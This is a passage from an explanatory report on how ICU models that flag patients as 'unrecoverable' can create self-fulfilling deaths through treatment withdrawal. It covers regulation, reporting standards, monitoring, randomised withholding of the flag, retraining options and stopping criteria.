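| Past share with treatment withdrawn | 20% | 60% |
| Survival in the records, which the model learns | 16.4% | 9.2% |
| Flagged at a 10% threshold | No | Yes |
| Survival if staff withdraw treatment from everyone flagged | 16.4% | 2% |

The model turns a difference in treatment into an apparent difference in prognosis, and acting on the flag then causes 72 more deaths among the uninsured. A standard fairness check might miss this, because the model's predictions match the recorded outcomes in both groups. Comparing false-positive rates would show a gap. But Prince and colleagues cite a proof that when groups' outcomes differ, a model generally can't be calibrated for each group and also have equal error rates. A developer might therefore dismiss the gap as unavoidable, even though the outcomes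 in this example differ only because staff treated the groups differently.

Removing insurance status from the inputs may not help. Prince and colleagues warn that other variables can act as proxies. For example, a health condition can be a proxy for race if it is more common in one racial group. A patient's address or record of earlier care might similarly be a proxy for insurance status. Without any proxy, the model would predict 12.8% for everyone, which is fairer but still too low.

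Prince and colleagues argue that AI may be less biased than individual doctors, and that its biases are easier to investigate. This could be true if developers compare how often staff withdrew treatment from equally ill patients in different groups before they compare the model's accuracy across those groups.

### What regulators and reporting standards require

None of the American guidance or reporting standards below includes a specific request for developers to show how a prediction changes treatment. The European rules give regulators more scope to request this.

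In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains which software does not count as a medical device. FDA issued a revised version on January 6 and replaced it on January 29. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the January 6 version, concluded that this version kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

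Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as an EEG.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

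A neuroprognostic model that reads EEGs or brain scans is therefore a device. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is also a device, and this would probably include software that sends a flag directly to the family.

FDA's position is less clear for a mortality score based on age, diagnosis and routine blood tests. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if doctors use it for planning before the operation. It does regulate software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate escalation of care. An "unrecoverable" flag that doctors consider over several days might resemble the transplant example, although it could lead to a patient's death much sooner.

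For software outside device regulation, FDA guidance recommends a plain description of the algorithm, the data and the results of validation studies. These recommendations do not include evidence about what doctors do after they see a prediction. Other rules set the evidence requirements for devices.

In the European Union, the AI Act classifies healthcare systems by intended purpose, autonomy and potential impact. De Lazzaro and colleagues report that many decision-support systems in intensive care count as high-risk and must therefore meet requirements for risk management, transparency, human oversight and monitoring after launch. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, puts software in its highest risk class if decisions based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers must provide clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. A regulator could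 reasonably ask for data on treatment withdrawals under these rules, but the rules do not specifically mention such data.

Reporting standards have a narrower purpose. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) explains how to report studies that develop a prediction model or evaluate its performance, which differ from studies of how the model changes treatment.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging such studies, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Several questions are useful here, including those on whether the outcome was appropriate, whether the inputs were available at the time of prediction, and whether researchers handled censored patients properly. No question covers how the model's predictions affect treatment. The refitted model in the intensive-care example correctly predicted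 2% survival because staff had withdrawn treatment, and it could still do well on the questions about performance.

The tool from Moons and colleagues also places more emphasis on fairness than its 2019 version, including whether the data represent the relevant patients. In the insurance example, uninsured patients already make up half the data, so better representation would not correct the error. The tool's questions are a minimum, so a committee can add one about how many deaths followed withdrawal.

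### Evidence to demand before approval

Compliance with these rules and standards is therefore not enough to show that an unrecoverable flag is safe to act on. An approving committee should ask for:

- a statement of what the model predicts and under which treatment, with results for different assumptions about patients whose treatment was withdrawn
- the number of flagged patients whose treatment continued, how many recovered, and the highest recovery rate the data allow
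- the same figures for each major patient group, alongside past rates of withdrawal among equally ill patients
- a comparison with doctors' own prognoses, made in patients whose treatment continued
- evidence of how clinicians' decisions change when they see the exact display the hospital plans to use
- the names of the people who answer for the data, the threshold and the overall pattern of decisions, at least one of whom can switch the flag off

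If the developer can't say what happened to flagged patients who stayed on treatment, the committee should allow only silent testing. If the developer has good evidence about those patients but nobody knows how the flag affects care, the committee should let clinicians see the flag only as part of a trial.

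## Monitoring and retraining after the system is in use

Hospitals usually monitor a model on a dashboard after launch. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* suggests indicators such as discrimination, calibration, error rates, subgroup results, the number of alerts and how often staff override them. The accuracy indicators compare predictions with outcomes that staff may have changed because of those predictions. In the two-group intensive care unit, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.84 while 90 more patients died.

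A dashboard can also make a useful model look bad. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated staff treating patients flagged by a published model that predicts deterioration on hospital wards. As staff acted on more alerts and prevented more of the predicted events, the measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing, even though the model's true accuracy stayed the same. A hospital that believed this figure might abandon a model that was helping staff prevent deterioration.

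*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible reasons for a change in a model's measured performance: the treatment the model prompts, new habits among staff, a different mix of patients, and real decay of the model. A hospital can't distinguish between these using accuracy figures alone.

### How models spoil their own data and each other's

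Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used 130,000 intensive-care admissions from Boston and New York to simulate what happens when hospitals keep using and retraining models (*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, 2022; final version in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2023). They assumed that staff act on some of a model's correct warnings and prevent the predicted outcome. In those cases, the record shows a patient who looked likely to die but survived.

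In the first scenario, the researchers retrained a mortality model on such records, each time setting its threshold to catch 90% of deaths. Even when staff prevented the outcome after only 5% of correct warnings, one round of retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. That interval was unusually bad, and the average over all rounds, a fall from 0.60 to 0.48, is probably a better guide. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity in the published version fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining.

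In the second scenario, a hospital first used a model that predicts kidney injury, and developers later built a new mortality model from the hospital's records. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. Preventing some of those injuries also prevented deaths, which lowered the new model's specificity by 8% to 15%. In the third scenario, both models ran at once. Acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other prediction out of date. When staff acted on three-quarters of correct warnings, the share of mortality predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 49% to 35%.

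These scenarios mostly concern rescue, so they don't show how much damage an unrecoverable flag would do. But the second suggests that the damage can spread to other models, because deaths that follow a flag enter the hospital's records and become training data for any mortality model later built from those records.

### When the false-positive rate is a better guide

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the opposite case, in which patients die because a model wrongly predicted their death. They used 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model falsely predicted death for a new patient and clinicians trusted it, the simulation changed the recorded outcome from survival to death. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered records and reset its threshold to give a 20% false-positive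 rate on those records. They tested it on separate patients whose outcomes they had not changed.

When clinicians always trusted the model, its AUC stayed stable through repeated updates while its false-positive rate kept rising. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but it flagged a growing share of those who would survive. The rate rose more slowly when clinicians followed the model only some of the time. Adam and colleagues conclude that the false-positive rate is a more reliable sign of this kind of feedback than the AUC.

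A hospital can't simply add the false-positive rate to its dashboard, because the rate rose in patients whom the flag had not affected. Among patients whose doctors act on the flag, the rate falls, from 25% to 3% in the two-group example. A sudden drop after launch, with no change to the model, is therefore a warning.

Adam and colleagues also propose checking whether sensitivity rises after launch, which requires no protected patients. Any death caused by a flag is one the model predicted, so these deaths raise sensitivity. In one simulation, a model trained on 1,000 patients had a false-positive rate of 5%. The test detected the loop after 440 new patients, when the rate had hardly changed. With only 100 training patients, the test detected the loop after 40 new patients, but by then the false-positive rate had reached 25%.

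The test would not detect the harm in the two-group example, which is 90 extra deaths. Sensitivity rises from 67% to 71%. With 1,000 patients before launch and 1,000 after, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time, so the rise would not trigger an alarm at the usual 5% level.

### What to log for each patient

In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track everyone affected by a model's predictions. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, offer a standard format called MedLog, which creates a record each time a model runs. Its nine fields cover matters such as the model version, the inputs, the output and the user, and the hospital can add the outcome later. A general format can't specify which treatment decisions matter, so a hospital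 that uses an unrecoverable flag should log at least:

- the prediction, its time, the model version, the threshold and the age of each input
- whether the system showed or withheld the prediction, and who opened it and when
- organ support and code status just before the prediction, and every later change
- each treatment limitation, with its time, who decided on it and why, and whether the flag came up in the discussion
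- the time and cause of death, or the survivor's consciousness and independence at six months

The reason for limiting treatment is the hardest item to record accurately, because doctors may not know how much a flag influenced them. Checking when they opened the flag is useful, because a flag opened two hours after the team agreed on comfort care did not cause that decision.

In a trial in Bern, MedLog kept records of an early-warning model for 212 intensive-care patients over 114 days. Doctors had complained of alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, so the hospital stopped sending those. The log also revealed a fault that bedside staff could not see. As a patient's last laboratory results got older, the predicted risk fell, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A model that flags patients as unrecoverable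 could have a similar fault, because staff often order fewer tests once they have limited treatment.

Few hospitals have published results like these. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found limited direct evidence on monitoring live systems, mainly from high-income settings and much of it from radiology.

### Withholding the flag from a random tenth of patients

A hospital can measure a flag's effect most directly by withholding the flag for some patients at random. Suppose the hospital in the two-group example hides the score for 50 of the 500 patients in each group. The model still runs and the log still records its output. The screen shows that no score is available, because doctors might read a blank as good news. Doctors treat these patients as they did before launch, which in this example means continuing treatment for everyone.

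| | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in group B | 450 | 50 |
| Survivors in group B | 9 (2%) | 10 (20%) |
| 95% interval for survival in B | 1% to 4% | 11% to 33% |
| False-positive rate, both groups | 3% | 25% |
| AUC, both groups | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The model appears much more accurate where its score is shown, and patients in group B die more often there. Ten of the 50 patients whose flag was hidden survived (20%), compared with nine of the 450 whose flag was shown (2%). Because patients were assigned at random, showing the flag probably caused the higher death rate.

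The size of the harm is much less certain. The difference in survival is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 31. That means about 81 extra deaths among the 450 patients whose doctors saw the flag, though the true number could plausibly be from 41 to 140. This estimate is precise enough to justify switching off the display, but not to determine group B's exact prognosis.

Most real flags would mark patients with far lower chances of recovery. If 1% of flagged patients would recover with continued treatment, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 would, even with the flag hidden. A hospital would therefore learn very little from seeing no recoveries in such a group, and would have to pool its results with other hospitals or continue for years. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate when an effect is too subtle to detect with the available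 patients and further testing is costly or unethical, unless some other method can detect the effect.

Doctors may still withdraw treatment when the score is hidden. If they withdrew it from 40% of group B, only about six of the 50 would survive, and that count would understate how many could have recovered. Doctors may also apply what they have learned from the flag to these patients, which would make the flag look less harmful than it is.

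### Is withholding ethical?

Ansari and colleagues object that withholding a tool from some patients amounts to a permanent randomised trial. Once staff rely on the tool, patients without it may be at risk or receive less than their share of care. The objection is strong for a sepsis alarm that has been shown to help, because a patient whose alarm is hidden may miss early treatment.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, defend keeping a holdout group of patients who receive no score. They argue that if the model influences every patient's care, its predictions become unreliable for the whole population, whereas a holdout group limits the harm to the people in it. They accept that this reasoning fails where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without a score.

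Their mathematical argument assumes that more accurate scores lead to better outcomes, which is false in the two-group example, where acting on an accurate model leads to more deaths. But this makes it easier to defend withholding an unrecoverable flag. Only one of the 50 patients in the hidden group would have survived if doctors had seen the flag, so hiding it saved about nine lives.

Withholding a correct flag may prolong burdensome treatment for someone who could have had a more peaceful death. But doctors can still examine the patient, meet with the family and stop treatment based on their own judgment. Patients without the flag receive the same care that everyone received before launch. As long as no trial has shown that the flag benefits patients, an ethics committee could reasonably approve withholding it, with regular reviews of the results. If the flag later proves beneficial, the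 hospital should withhold it from a smaller share of patients or stop withholding it.

### Correcting the figures without withholding

Where a hospital can't withhold the flag, Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how accurate the model would have looked if nobody had acted on it. For the share of flagged patients who die, the correction is

corrected share = observed share − (change in the overall death rate due to the model) / (share of patients flagged)

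In the two-group example, 98% of flagged patients die. The model raised the overall death rate by 9 percentage points and flagged half the patients, so the corrected share is 0.98 − 0.09/0.5 = 0.80. This matches the 80% of group B who would have died with treatment.

The 9-point correction is hard to calculate because the hospital needs to know how much withdrawing treatment lowers survival in these patients. If it assumes that everyone whose treatment stopped would have died anyway, the correction is zero and the model's figure stays at 98%. The method works better for treatments whose effects researchers have measured in trials. It assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient, but a coma patient may receive a new score every day.

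### Ways to retrain, and what they cost

Retraining raises a separate problem, because a hospital can detect the harm and still train the next model on the resulting deaths. The table shows the survival rate each approach would predict for group B, whose true survival rate with treatment is 20%.

| Approach | Predicted survival in B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refit to recent patients whose score was shown | 2% | Treats the deaths as proof |
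| Freeze the model | 20% | Misses any improvement in treatment |
| Leave out everyone flagged since launch | 20%, from old records | Learns nothing new about B |
| Count influenced outcomes at a tenth of their weight | 18% | Relies on an arbitrary weight and old records |
| Refit only to patients whose score was hidden | 20% (interval 11% to 33%) | Few patients, who lose any benefit of the score |

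Freezing the model is the simplest approach, and the loss of accuracy can be modest. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared a frozen model with one that developers retrained every six months. Over six years, the frozen model had an average AUC of 0.875 and the retrained one 0.893. Adam and colleagues found that a model frozen in 1997 did worse than an updated one when the new data were clean, but better when feedback had corrupted the data. A frozen model can still cause deaths, because staff keep acting on the same flag.

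Retraining on only the latest data is risky. Earlier research had favoured refitting to the past year because the model adapts quickly. When Adam and colleagues added feedback, this became one of the worst options because it discarded the older records, which had been slowing the rise in false positives.

Among the remedies that Adam and colleagues tested, leaving out flagged patients worked best and did almost as well as removing exactly the corrupted records. Vaid and colleagues tried removing patients whose care a prediction had changed, and also telling the model which patients these were, but neither fully restored performance. Removal also requires good logs. Without them, developers may have to discard every flagged patient's record, including those of patients whose doctors ignored the flag, whose outcomes would be the most informative.

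A holdout group avoids these problems if it is large enough. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose its size by minimising the total cost:

total cost = *k*<sub>1</sub>*n* + *k*<sub>2</sub>(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

Here *N* is the number of patients, *n* the number held out, *k*<sub>1</sub> the average cost for a patient without a score, and *k*<sub>2</sub>(*n*) the average cost for a patient scored by a model trained on *n* patients. Holding out more patients makes the next model better but leaves more of them without a score. For a model of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in pregnancy, the best number to hold out was about 10,000 of 400,000 pregnancies, or 2.6%.

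An intensive care unit would need to put a much larger share of its patients in the holdout group. Under the assumptions that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider typical, the best size for that group grows with the square root of the population. If everything else stayed the same, a population of 4,000 would need a holdout group of about 1,000, or a quarter of all patients. Hospitals would probably have to share a holdout group.

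Developers also have to keep the holdout patients separate when they retrain. In the two-group example, refitting to all 500 patients in group B, including the 50 whose score was hidden, gives a prediction of 3.8%. Developers can't use flagged patients who stayed on treatment as a substitute for the holdout, because those patients may have had better prospects.

Even refitting the model perfectly does not remove the danger. The holdout group gives the correct estimate of 20% for group B, but that is below the hospital's threshold of 25%, so staff would continue to withdraw treatment. To save those patients, the hospital has to change the threshold or what staff do when a patient falls below it.

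### Signs that should stop the system

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are missing or performance leaves limits set in advance. For an unrecoverable flag, the limits should concern treatment and survival as well as accuracy. The hospital should stop showing the flag if any of these things happen:

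- Flagged patients survive more often when the score is hidden, by more than a margin agreed before launch.
- More flagged patients recover on continued treatment than the developer's evidence allows. If the true rate were 1%, three or more recoveries among 50 such patients would happen only about 1.4% of the time.
- Staff withdraw treatment more often or earlier than before launch from patients who are no sicker, or do so before the 72-hour assessment in coma after cardiac arrest.
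- The false-positive rate drops suddenly although nobody has changed the model.
- The log no longer shows who saw the flag, or why treatment stopped.

Changes in the rate of withdrawal are the quickest to detect, because the hospital can count withdrawals within days, while recovery can take months. Waiting for a significant difference in survival could lead to many deaths, so a clear rise in withdrawals that the patients' condition can't explain should be enough to pause the display of flags. The model can keep running silently while the hospital investigates. For every flagged patient who is still alive and under a treatment limitation, staff should also reconsider, without the flag, whether that limitation is justified.
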